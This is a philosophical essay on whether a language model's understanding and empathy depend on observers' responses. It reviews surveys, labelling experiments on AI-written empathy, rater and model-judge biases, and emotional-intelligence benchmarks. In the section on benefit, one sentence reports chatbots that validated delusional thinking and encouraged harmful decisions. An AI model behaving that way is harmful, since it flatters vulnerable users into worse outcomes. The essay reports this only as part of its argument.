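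But variety among the mechanisms is not enough to show that understanding is response-dependent. Pendulum clocks, quartz watches and sundials work in different ways, but they are all timekeepers because of what they do, not how people respond to them. Functionalists have always expected different materials and mechanisms to play the same role. To rule out such a shared role, a defender of response-dependence would have to show that the accepted mechanisms have nothing relevant in common at any level of description, including what they enable a system to do.

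Researchers could investigate this by building systems that answer questions about some topic equally well but in different ways. Some would store their answers, some would apply a general rule, and others would combine many narrow rules. Judges would read accurate summaries of the systems, without knowing whether each described a person or a machine, and say which systems understood the topic. The researchers would then look for a way to predict the verdicts from features of the systems alone, and test it on new systems and judges.

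Finding such a rule would not be enough to refute the reply, since scientists can also predict colour judgements from reflectance and lighting. To do so they use facts about human eyes, without which there would be little reason to group those reflectances together. The reply would fail if the property in the rule also explained something besides the verdicts. Suppose that judges accept just those systems that use the same information in many answers, and that these systems also cope better when the topic changes. The judges would then be detecting a property that matters whether or not anyone responds to it. The reply would gain support if fully informed judges kept agreeing about new systems while every property that predicted their verdicts predicted nothing else. If informed judges did not agree at all, their responses could at most settle what counts as understanding for one group or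 another.

The researchers could also show the judges any verdict that departed from their usual pattern. Someone who learns that two matching surfaces have different reflectances still says, correctly, that they look the same colour. But a judge who has said that a system understands might change her mind on learning that it stored its answers, like others she has rejected. If she says "then I was wrong", she is treating her verdict as an attempt to detect something. People seem to react this way when they discover that a pupil has memorized a paragraph, and their reaction counts against the reply. But pupils who memorize also tend to fail on new questions, so these cases do not show how people would react to a system that stored its answers and never failed.

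## What real judges respond to

An observer-based account of understanding needs judges who agree more as they improve. If better judges disagree as much as worse ones, the account has no ideal response to appeal to. The judges' verdicts must also depend on features of the model that bear on understanding, not on its tone or the length of its replies. Researchers can study both requirements, and David Hume described in 1757 what it would take for a judge to improve.

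### Hume's good judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, compares beauty with colour. We call the way an object looks in daylight to a healthy eye its true colour, and we ignore the opinion of someone with jaundice. Hume thinks that beauty is likewise what pleases people whose faculties are in good order, but that few people qualify. A good critic notices small details, has practice in the art, has compared many works, sets prejudice aside and has the good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. The joint verdict of such critics is "the true standard of taste and beauty".

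Much of this applies to judges of language models. Hume says that someone who has seen few paintings will admire the "coarsest daubing", and someone who has never used another chatbot may likewise be impressed by ELIZA. He also warns that a florid style can please at first and soon become tiresome, so a critic should look at a work more than once, as should anyone judging a chatbot's first reply.

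To explain what he means by noticing details, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says the same but tastes iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. A functionalist can use this story, because the men detected something that was in the wine whether or not anyone tasted it. New questions about other moons could serve the same purpose as emptying the barrel. Hume himself thinks one man's taste can be better than another's even if nobody finds a key, although this is then harder to prove. A defender of response-dependence can add that the key explains the taste of iron, but only drinkers can settle whether that taste spoils the wine.

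Hume admits that it is hard to say how to recognize good critics. He answers that whether a person has good sense and is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. Practice and comparison are the easiest qualities to investigate, because we can describe them without saying which verdicts are correct. Researchers can therefore ask whether people who have practiced and compared more also agree more about language models.

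### What the public says

Most surveys have asked about consciousness rather than understanding. According to the University of Waterloo's summary of a 2024 paper by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, two-thirds of 300 people in the United States attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who used it more attributed more consciousness to it. Colombatto said that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

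A follow-up suggests that this was an overstatement. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100. Although 57 per cent chose a number above 1, the median rating was only 6, which leaves open the possibility that ChatGPT is conscious but hardly amounts to judging that it is.

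The participants also rated 20 other mental states. States related to intelligence, such as reasoning, knowing and planning, averaged 59 out of 100, while states related to experience, such as happiness and fear, averaged 12. Understanding presumably belongs with the first group, so the figures for consciousness probably understate how readily people would say that a model understands.

Other surveys found different proportions, partly because their questions differed. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that in 2023 one in five American adults believed some AI systems were sentient. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes a Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries. About a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and southern Europeans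 were more open to the idea.

Some of these answers may not be judgements. Shevlin distinguishes attributions that people would sincerely endorse from "ironic" ones, like those we make about characters in a novel, and adds that many users of companion chatbots may not know which kind theirs are. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* makes a similar distinction, and the 2026 paper warns that the same words can express a genuine belief or only a verbal endorsement. The distinction matters because, on a judgement-dependent account, only real judgements can settle whether a model understands. Colombatto and colleagues found one sign of a gap between words and beliefs. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also reported trusting it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice.

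### Practice and expertise

So far, studies have not found the consistent difference between heavy and light users that we would expect if practice made people better judges of language models. In the 2024 paper, people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. In the follow-up, Colombatto and colleagues found no clear relation between these attributions and how often people used chatbots, but a strong one with how often they used companion apps such as Replika. The apps may encourage people to see minds in machines, or people who already see minds there may be more likely to use the apps.

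In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 1,530 American adults a simulated model that answered in text or speech and called itself either "I" or "the system". Adults under 27 gave consistently lower ratings than older generations. This may be because the younger adults had more practice with such systems, but generations also differ in many other ways.

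AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems have subjective experience almost as much as the public does. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. When asked how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, the median researcher said 1 per cent and the median member of the public said 5 per cent. The spread of answers is a better measure of convergence than the median. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 22 percentage points for researchers and 24 for the public. For the probability that such a system would exist by 2034, it was about 32 points in both groups.

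This is weak evidence against convergence, because people who know how to build neural networks may know little about consciousness. The researchers were unsure whether anyone could recognize subjective experience in a machine. Their median estimate was 60 per cent, the same as the public's.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked about something closer to understanding. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 researchers from fields including linguistics, neuroscience and machine learning chose the criteria that mattered to their idea of intelligence. Handling new kinds of data, adapting to new tasks and reasoning were each chosen by more than 80 per cent. But the researchers were divided over whether the language models of the time were intelligent, with about 29 per cent saying yes, 40 per cent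 disagreeing and 31 per cent strongly disagreeing. In a list of animals and machines, the models were called intelligent less often than ants but more often than amoebas.

Less experienced researchers were more likely to call the models intelligent. About 56 per cent of students and 48 per cent of postdoctoral researchers did so, compared with about 23 per cent of senior researchers. The survey doesn't show whether the senior researchers had more practice or more prejudice, a distinction that would matter to Hume. Researchers whose goal was to create intelligent technology were more likely to call existing models intelligent, perhaps because they knew the models better or because they wanted their own project to succeed.

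Only about a third of the researchers said that the models lacked understanding. Højer and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 survey in which specialists in language technology divided evenly over whether models trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The difference is weak evidence of a growing consensus, because the surveys used different wording and the models had improved a great deal in between. Hume could treat two thousand years of admiration for Homer as evidence because the poems stayed the same while their readers changed. Testing whether judges of a language model are converging likewise requires keeping the model fixed.

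### Does an explanation break the spell?

There is little experimental evidence on whether teaching people about AI systems changes what they attribute to a model, and most of it suggests that it doesn't. Turing predicted that people who learn how a machine works will stop seeing it as intelligent, and many educators hope he was right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends teaching people both how AI systems produce their output and that fluent language does not demonstrate understanding.

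The most detailed experiment comes from Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how models generate text, while the companion video described models as possible social partners with intentions. The fourth group watched no video. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

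The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, from 2.40 in the other groups. For cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, the average rose from 4.47 to 5.00. The machine video did not lower the ratings. Those for emotions were already too low to fall much, but those for cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings, even when it did not change them.

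Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people in August 2025, using ten of the capacities, and the companion video had the same effect. Ratings of cognitive capacities were somewhat lower, at 5.22 compared with 5.58 nine months earlier. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology, which would fit Turing's prediction better than the result of the machine video does.

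Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, also found that framing a news story about language models in computational or humanlike terms made no difference to how 529 people rated ChatGPT's mental capacities. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, earlier research found that people keep attributing mental states to artificial agents after learning that the agents are artificial.

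None of this fairly tests Turing's claim, which was about someone who can predict or explain what the machine does. Nobody can do that for a large language model after a five-minute video, and even specialists can trace only parts of what happens inside one. A better test would use a small system that people could fully understand, such as the network that adds on a clock with 113 hours. Researchers could ask people whether the network understands addition, teach them to follow its calculation, and then ask again.

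The results still pose a problem for Proudfoot's average interrogator. If short messages can change what ordinary people attribute to a model, a defender must specify which messages the interrogator is allowed to have heard. For example, it isn't obvious that an interrogator who has just watched an advertisement for a companion app is judging under suitable conditions.

### What makes an answer convincing

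Judges can also be wrong about particular answers. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were correct, and half contradicted themselves. One stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned diving there. The experiment resembles the test in Hume's story, with a contradiction in place of the key.

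People noticed many of the contradictions. They gave the same answer as Theta 85 per cent of the time when its reply was consistent and 62 per cent of the time when it was not. In the group that had watched the machine video, agreement with inconsistent replies fell to 57 per cent. The video seems to have made these people read more carefully, though it had not changed what they thought models could do.

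They were much worse at detecting falsehood. They agreed with Theta 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 71 per cent when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose questions that few people could answer, so the result does not show that judges never notice mistakes. But many people ask chatbots about things they don't know, and a coherent reply can then persuade them whether or not it is true.

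Colombatto and colleagues obtained a similar result. Their participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answers. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62 per cent of the time. When it conflicted with their own answer, people switched 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy did not improve. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to switch. But the intelligence ratings had no detectable relation to the accuracy of the advice, even among people who gave their ratings afterwards. Nobody told participants which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn how good the advice was.

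Style has more influence on judgements of consciousness. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and remarks about the speaker's past make a model seem more conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and expressions of emotion influenced people more than apparent knowledge did. The same cue also made a model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. More practice might teach all of them to notice the cue, but it would not by itself make them agree about what it meant.

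Companies collect judgements of answers on a much larger scale by asking people to rank a chatbot's replies. Raters tend to favour long replies, neat formatting, a confident tone and agreement with opinions they have already expressed. These preferences are sometimes justified. A good explanation of the Moon's rotation, for example, may be longer than a bad one because it mentions the tides. Researchers can test whether raters want the content or the length by padding a reply with repetition and checking whether raters rank it higher.

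Developers also use language models to rank replies, and these models have their own biases. One is position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears. Suppose two replies are equally good, but a model chooses the first one in 70 of 100 comparisons. If researchers show every pair in both orders, each reply will win half the time, and the bias cancels out. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own replies, is harder to correct. Changing the order doesn't remove it, and the model's replies may be better than the others. To find out whether they are, researchers need an independent standard, such as a mathematical problem whose answer they can check.

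Calling these tendencies biases assumes that a judge's verdict can be wrong. Functionalists can easily explain how, since padding a reply adds nothing to what the model can do. Defenders of an observer-based account need another explanation. The best is probably that a preference is a bias if the judge would give it up once she knew she had it. A rater who discovers that she has been rewarding repetition will probably want to change her rankings, but not if she discovers that she has been rewarding clear examples. This gives some content to Hume's requirement that judges be free from prejudice without first assuming which verdicts are true.

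### When disagreement counts against the observers

Biases that judges can correct are no more a problem for the transparency model than orange street lamps are for the textbook account of colour. It would be much more serious if practised, informed and unprejudiced judges examined the same language model and still disagreed after every correction. The transparency model would then imply either that there is no answer to whether the language model understands or that the answer differs from one group of judges to another.

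The surveys do not show that kind of disagreement, because hardly any participants were well placed by Hume's standards. Most gave their opinion of ChatGPT or AI systems in general, without examining the same conversations or hearing one another's reasons. Two researchers in the survey by Højer and colleagues could have disagreed because they were thinking of different models.

A proper test of convergence would start with people who disagree and give them all practice with the same unchanging model. Suppose sceptics begin by rating the model's understanding of the Moon's rotation at 20 out of 100, while enthusiasts rate it at 80. If both groups end near 60, their opinions have converged. If the sceptics rise to 40 and the enthusiasts to 100, the average has risen by 20 points, but the groups are as far apart as before.

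Agreement alone would not be enough either, since the same bad influence might have affected everyone. The companion video moved people in the same direction without giving them any practice in judging a model. Judges who have really improved should change their verdict when a feature relevant to understanding changes, such as when researchers substitute a model that fails on new questions, but not when only the formatting changes.

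Even complete success in such a test would not favour the transparency model over functionalism. The transparency model needs the examiners to converge, but functionalism can explain either result. Functionalists can say that the examiners converge because practice helps them detect understanding, as training helps dermatologists detect harmful moles. If the examiners stay divided, functionalists can say that some of them have missed something. *Deflating Deflationism* even accepts that everyone who thinks language models have minds may be mistaken.

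### Tolerating disagreement, as with taste

A defender of an observer-based account may answer that some disagreement is harmless, as Hume thought it was in literature. A reader may prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps the historian Tacitus at fifty, without being mistaken at any age. Tastes also vary with the customs of a time and place. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says there is no standard for deciding between them.

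This leaves room for plenty of agreement. Hume thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as wrong as saying that a molehill was as high as the mountain on Tenerife. Similarly, good judges might all agree that a model that can answer new questions about Jupiter's moons understands more than ELIZA, but disagree about whether it understands enough for the word to apply. The differences between Arabic speakers and southern Europeans could also be of this kind, unless they come from something those people would regard as a prejudice.

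The defence is reasonable for borderline cases, but if the two teachers who read the Moon transcript differ only as admirers of Ovid and Tacitus do, neither is wrong, and there is no single answer to whether the model understands. That is harmless when friends prefer different authors, but a student deciding whether to rely on the model for the next question needs evidence that does not depend on the teacher's temperament, and can get it by checking the model's answers.

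Hume also gives a reason to doubt that the disagreement is one of taste. He observed that critics all praise elegance and simplicity but disagree about which works have them, whereas in science people often find that they agree once they have explained their terms. The researchers in the survey by Højer and colleagues look like Hume's critics, since most of them shared criteria of intelligence and still reached different verdicts. But for each of the three most popular criteria, between 54 and 59 per cent said that the models lacked it, and researchers can test whether a model can handle new kinds of data. If they saw the same test results and still disagreed about whether the model was intelligent, that would support the comparison with taste. If they agreed after seeing the results, their original disagreement was about what the model could do.

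## Empathy: the strongest candidate for an observer-based account

An observer-based account looks more promising for empathy than for understanding or reasoning, because how a person takes an empathic reply seems to be part of what makes the reply good. A student can check a model's answers to judge whether to rely on it for the next question, but someone who has just had bad news can't find out that way whether the model is good to confide in. Much depends, though, on what people mean by "empathy".

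### Four things called empathy

Suppose Leila tells her colleague Tom that she has failed the last exam for a job she spent two years training for. Tom may recognize that she is more ashamed than disappointed. He may share the feeling, so that his own mood drops. He may care about her and call her that weekend even though he is busy. He may also make her feel understood.

Each of these can occur without the others. A swindler can recognize shame and exploit it. A baby that cries because another baby is crying shares a distress it does not recognize. A tongue-tied friend can care deeply about Leila and still leave her feeling that nobody understands. A horoscope can make her feel understood although its author has never heard of her.

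Psychologists usually call recognizing another person's feelings the cognitive dimension of empathy, sharing those feelings the emotional dimension, and caring about the person the motivational dimension. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* expects machines to recognize feelings well, but holds that existing AI systems neither share people's feelings nor feel concern for them. The psychologist Mark Davis and his coauthors, whose work the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes, warn against the "jingle fallacy" of treating different things as the same because they share a name. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) criticizes researchers for sometimes dismissing a system because it lacks "real" empathy, and proposes examining particular combinations of capabilities instead.

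### Feeling understood and being understood

Making someone feel understood is response-dependent almost by definition:

*A reply makes a person feel understood if and only if that person feels understood as a result of reading it.*

Anyone who grasps the words can know this without investigation, and no expert on Tom's brain could overrule Leila. But her feeling settles the matter, not her opinion about it. Her judgement that she feels understood rests on her awareness of the feeling, as in Wright's example of pain. The property is therefore response-dependent but not judgement-dependent.

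The sentence is safe because it covers only one reader on one occasion. People who call a reply comforting usually mean that it would comfort most people in Leila's position, so we have to specify the readers and the conditions. We could choose people who have recently had a similar disappointment and who read the reply alone and sober. This is easier than specifying ideal judges of understanding, since we don't have to pick out readers who get the answer right. We still have to decide whether the readers know who wrote the reply.

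Feeling understood also involves a belief that can be false. Yin, Jia and Wakslak observe in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) that people want to feel heard so that they perceive themselves as understood, validated and valued. If Tom sends the same message to everyone who fails an exam, Leila may read it and feel that he has understood her, even though he hasn't thought about her at all.

Leila's response is less authoritative about the other things called empathy. She knows better than anyone what she feels, so she can judge whether Tom's description fits, but a vague description would fit almost anybody. A more revealing test would be whether Tom can predict what she will want to do next. Whether his spirits sank is a fact about him, and whether he cares depends on what he would do if helping her were inconvenient and nobody would find out. Leila and all her friends could be wrong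 about any of this.

Care as an activity comes closest to being an exception. A nurse whose patients always feel ignored is probably not caring for them well, even if her motives are kind. But a patient can feel well looked after by a nurse who gave them the wrong medicine, so the patient's response is at most one of several conditions for good care.

### The effect of an AI label

Early experiments on AI-written messages relied on onlookers. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes one in which medical professionals compared doctors' replies on an internet forum with a chatbot's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the chatbot's in 78.6 per cent of 585 cases and found them more empathetic. But an onlooker's opinion cannot settle whether the patient felt understood.

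Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked recipients how heard they felt. Participants described a complicated situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a person or an AI system, with a sometimes false label saying which it was. They felt more heard by the AI replies than by the human ones, but less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by both.

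Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of a reply's supposed author in nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI system wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that it came from another person. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while their partner supposedly wrote a reply. They rated the reply as more empathic if they thought a person had written it. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study as a class project with a newer model and found a somewhat larger effect.

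A similar effect appears with medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathic when it was labeled as written by AI. Their ratings were just as low when the label named both a human and AI.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) measured closeness instead of empathy. German students answered eight personal questions online, reading a partner's answer to each question after giving their own. The researchers varied both who had written the partner's answers and who the students thought had written them. The students then chose one of nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner.

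| Experiment | People compared | What they rated | Effect of the AI label (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | empathy of a reply to their own experience | 0.34 lower |
| Zhao | 272 | empathy of a reply to their own experience | 0.47 lower |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement* | 700 | empathy of medical advice | 0.27 lower |
| Kleinert and colleagues | 334 | closeness to the partner | about 0.24 lower |

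Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. A *d* of 0.34 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed in a human author would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time. The figure for closeness is converted from the published result, which was that the label explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation left unexplained by other factors.

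These effects are modest. People in Zhao's study who thought the replies came from an AI still found them empathetic on average. Learning the source of a message therefore makes it seem somewhat less empathic to people, but they seldom stop calling it empathic altogether, unlike examiners, who would withdraw a candidate's mark after finding an earpiece.

Wenger and colleagues ran the studies closest to ordinary life, because all the labels were true and participants could choose the source of each reply. In the first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father just after he had died. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply from that source. They chose the human deck 57 per cent of the time, but rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. A second study, with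 196 students, gave almost the same results.

The human replies in those two studies came from five research assistants, who each had to write forty messages to imaginary people. A third study, with 195 students, used better replies, some written by trained crisis responders. Participants in that study chose the human deck 62 per cent of the time, and the AI's advantage in rated empathy shrank to 0.18 points. In the last study, 148 people described situations from their own lives and received replies written for them. Across the studies, Wenger and colleagues found that people preferred to receive empathy from humans but gave higher ratings to what the AI wrote.

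### Whose response counts?

If the transparency model were true of empathy in general, a reply would become less empathic when its reader learned that a machine had written it. This is unsurprising for comfort, since a reply that no longer comforts Leila is no longer comforting to her. But whatever recognized that she was ashamed did so before she saw the label, so either the label makes no difference to recognition or one of the two readers is in a poor position to judge it.

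A case for the uninformed reader starts from Turing's reason for hiding the machine, which was to stop the judge from marking it down for irrelevant features. The medical experiment suggests that labels do lead people to mark AI down in this way. People also rated the same advice as less reliable when the label mentioned AI (*d* = 0.28). If they had objected only to the lack of a caring person, they should have rated advice labelled as from a human and an AI together higher than advice labelled as from AI alone. They did not, which looks more like a general distrust of AI than a considered view about empathy.

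The informed reader's response also depends on what she expects of machines. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue that people initially expect little of AI's ability to experience emotions, and that these expectations affect how they respond to its support. If the expectations change, readers may respond differently to the same reply from the same model in five years' time. An observer-based account would then have to specify when the observer is judging, as it does with judgements of intelligence.

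However, most of the readers who did not know the truth in these experiments were misinformed rather than uninformed. Rubin and colleagues and Zhao falsely told people that a human had written to them. Someone moved by a letter because she has a false belief about its author is not obviously in favourable conditions. An uninformed reader would have no label and no opinion about the source, but few people who receive a warm message about their troubles lack an opinion about whether a person sent it.

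The label also affects ratings most for the parts of empathy where it matters most who wrote the reply. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that Rubin and colleagues prompted a model to write replies that emphasized different parts of empathy. People rated replies that showed an understanding of their feelings almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI. Replies that expressed shared feeling or concern seemed more empathic when people thought a human had written them. Zhao had people rate different aspects of a single reply and found a similar pattern, with no statistically significant effect on the cognitive aspect. This pattern is reasonable if readers have reason to doubt that a model shares their feelings but little reason to doubt that it has identified them. A general prejudice against machines would have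 lowered all the ratings.

The study by Kleinert and colleagues shows how badly an uninformed reader can misjudge a conversation partner. When students believed that their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people after personal questions, by 4.48 to 3.85 on the nine-point scale. The AI's answers revealed more about their supposed author, which seems to explain the difference. But those personal details were fictional, because the researchers had asked the model to invent six students and answer as them.

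Nobody had read the participants' answers either. The researchers had prepared all the partners' answers in advance, including the human ones, so each partner was in effect a lookup table. Closeness still rose by about 1.2 points when students thought the partner was human and by about 1.0 when they thought it was an AI. Their feeling of closeness was real, but it could not have been a response to being understood.

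The informed reader is therefore the better judge of whether the author shares her feelings or cares about her, because knowing the source gives her evidence about the author. Her response does not make it true that the author cares. When the question is whether a reply comforts people, neither reader is a better judge. We can say that it comforts those who think a person wrote it more than those who know a machine did, just as we can say a dish is tasty to one population and not to another.

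Informed readers also disagree with one another. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one person who used a chatbot to cope with stress complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Another knew it was a bot but felt it was trying to be understanding. If empathy depends on how replies make people feel, both can be right about the same chatbot.

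### Does empathy have to cost something?

The neuroscientist Anat Perry, who also worked on the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, doubts that machines can give people what they want from empathy. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that an AI gives up nothing by replying, so its reply cannot show the recipient that she is especially important. When Tom spends an evening listening to Leila, he gives up other things he could have done. A chatbot would respond the same way to anyone who typed the same words.

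People's choices give some support to an observer-based account of empathy. In experiments by Rubin and colleagues, many participants preferred waiting for a human reply over getting an AI reply immediately. Some even chose to wait for a person who would read their story but not reply, so they can't have been choosing the human for better wording.

The ratings of effort are harder to explain on Perry's view. Participants in the studies by Wenger and colleagues thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, even though they knew which was which. They may have been judging effort by the length and polish of the writing, and the five research assistants may well have been tired. Still, seeing more effort in the human replies can't be why people chose the human deck.

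It is also doubtful that empathy itself requires effort or sacrifice. An experienced nurse who finds it easy to comfort frightened patients is no less empathic than a colleague who finds it exhausting. Effort and sacrifice seem better treated as evidence of empathy. A person who gives something up to help has shown that she cares, while one who finds helping easy may care just as much without having had to show it. On this view, the problem with a chatbot's kind words is that they are weak evidence of concern, whether or not the chatbot cares.

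A stronger claim is that empathy requires feeling. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue that empathy limits in principle what medical AI can do. *Why care resists coding*, which reports their view, adds that a simulation can imitate the outward signs of empathy while lacking a caregiver's sensitivity to vulnerability and accountability. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* replies that this standard is stricter than the one health care normally uses. Medical researchers usually define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and a doctor can do both without sharing the feelings.

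Some of this disagreement disappears once we separate the different senses of "empathy". A doctor who calmly recognizes a patient's fear and says the right thing has empathy in the medical sense, and Montemayor and his coauthors can agree that a machine might do the same. The remaining question is whether patients need more than that. A patient who wants somebody to be sorry for her does not get what she wants if nobody is, even if she never finds out.

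Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (*In praise of empathic AI*) set aside whether a machine can be empathic and ask whether its expressions of empathy make the people who receive them better off. In their informal tests, ChatGPT kept expressing concern and did not favour one group of people over another, whereas humans tend to tire and to favour some groups over others. They conclude that such systems could relieve much suffering.

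This makes no claim about what empathy consists in, though it is sometimes taken for an observer-based account. Inzlicht and colleagues also say it is dishonest to use empathic AI without telling people, because most people think such a system has no real emotions. If a recipient's feelings determined whether she had received real empathy, she could not be deceived about that.

A recipient's feelings also don't settle whether she has benefited. The psychologist Desmond Ong warns in an interview with the Association for Psychological Science that validating language can do harm in the wrong context. Researchers have documented chatbots that validated delusional thinking and encouraged harmful decisions. A friend who tells Leila that she failed because she didn't revise may comfort her less than a chatbot that blames the examiners, but may do her more good. Inzlicht and colleagues raise a similar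 worry about empathy that never comes with moral judgement. A recipient-first view therefore needs some measure of benefit besides the recipient's immediate response.

Perry and Inzlicht have since co-written a review, *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026). In it, they agree that people rate AI's language as more empathic, that believing it comes from AI lowers the ratings, and that people still prefer human empathy. The review drew on 23 studies, many of them short-term, according to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column. Longer studies could show whether the preference for humans lasts, but not whether empathy requires feeling, since people who agree about all the ratings can still disagree about that.

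### Emotional skills that do not go together

A functionalist would look at what a model can do with information about people's feelings. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) tested nine models on 480 items in English and Chinese. Some items had a correct answer, such as which emotion a character felt, how a character would feel next or how serious a crisis was. Others asked the model to reply to someone in distress, and the study compared these replies in pairs to give each model an Elo rating, like those used to rank chess players.

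In English, the models that scored best on the questions with correct answers did not give the best replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 led on the questions, at 57 and 54 per cent, but came seventh and eighth out of nine for their replies. The three models with the best replies, Kimi-k2, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, came sixth, seventh and eighth on the questions. GPT-5's replies beat Kimi-k2's in only 1.4 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a draw.

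One Chinese example suggests why. A woman says she prepared a candlelit dinner for her anniversary, but her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a Chinese model that wrote some of the best replies, asked whether she had felt something stuck in her chest as she forced a smile through dinner. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed ways to communicate with her husband.

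The rankings show that a model can write replies people like without being especially good at identifying emotions. A tester could learn little from Leila's satisfaction with a reply about whether the model could have recognized her shame if she had tried to hide it. No model scored above 39 per cent on hidden emotions in English. The rankings cover only nine models, so they don't show that skill at recognizing emotion generally makes replies worse. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may have a different balance of skills.

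The answer key to such a test also needs care. In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the junior colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models said that the junior colleague felt aggrieved, while the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Because the colleague is fictional, only the story and people's reading of it determine what she felt, so a recognition test with such items partly measures agreement with experts. Researchers could avoid this by using real episodes and asking the people involved what they felt, ideally in private and soon afterwards.

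A functionalist can accept that a model has some of the abilities that make up empathy and lacks others. In people, recognizing a feeling and responding well to it usually develop together, though some perceptive people respond clumsily. In models, training can apparently improve one ability without improving the other.

### What a mechanism for empathy would have to do

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, identified ten tactics that people use to express empathy, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what someone has said. They suggest that models succeed with recipients because they have learned a well-liked template for combining these tactics. The psychologist Mark Thornton, whom the Association for Psychological Science also interviewed, compares AI's replies to the average of a crowd's guesses at a cow's weight, which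 is more accurate than most individual guesses. By averaging over what many people would say, a model avoids the mistakes any one of them might make.

Neither explanation rules out recognition, because a model has to work out what Leila feels before it can validate the right feeling. But the model could also be using a template so general that it suits almost any disappointment. A mechanistic theorist could test which of these happens by causal intervention. Researchers could look for an internal representation that differs between messages from people who are ashamed and messages from people who are merely disappointed, then alter it while the model answers Leila. If the reply changed from reassurance about her worth to practical advice about resitting the exam, the model would have been using a representation of her shame. If the reply stayed the same, her shame had probably made no difference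 to it.

An internal state corresponding to an emotion would not be enough to show that the model shared the emotion. Tom can know that Leila is sad while feeling cheerful himself, and a model might likewise represent her sadness without being in any state that works like sadness. To test for such a state, researchers could strengthen the representation and give the model an unrelated task after the conversation, such as assessing a business plan. If this made the model more pessimistic about the plan, and not just more likely to describe Leila as sad, the representation would have some of the effects that sadness has in people. The experiment could not show whether the model felt anything, which would still matter to those who hold that sharing an emotion requires feeling it.

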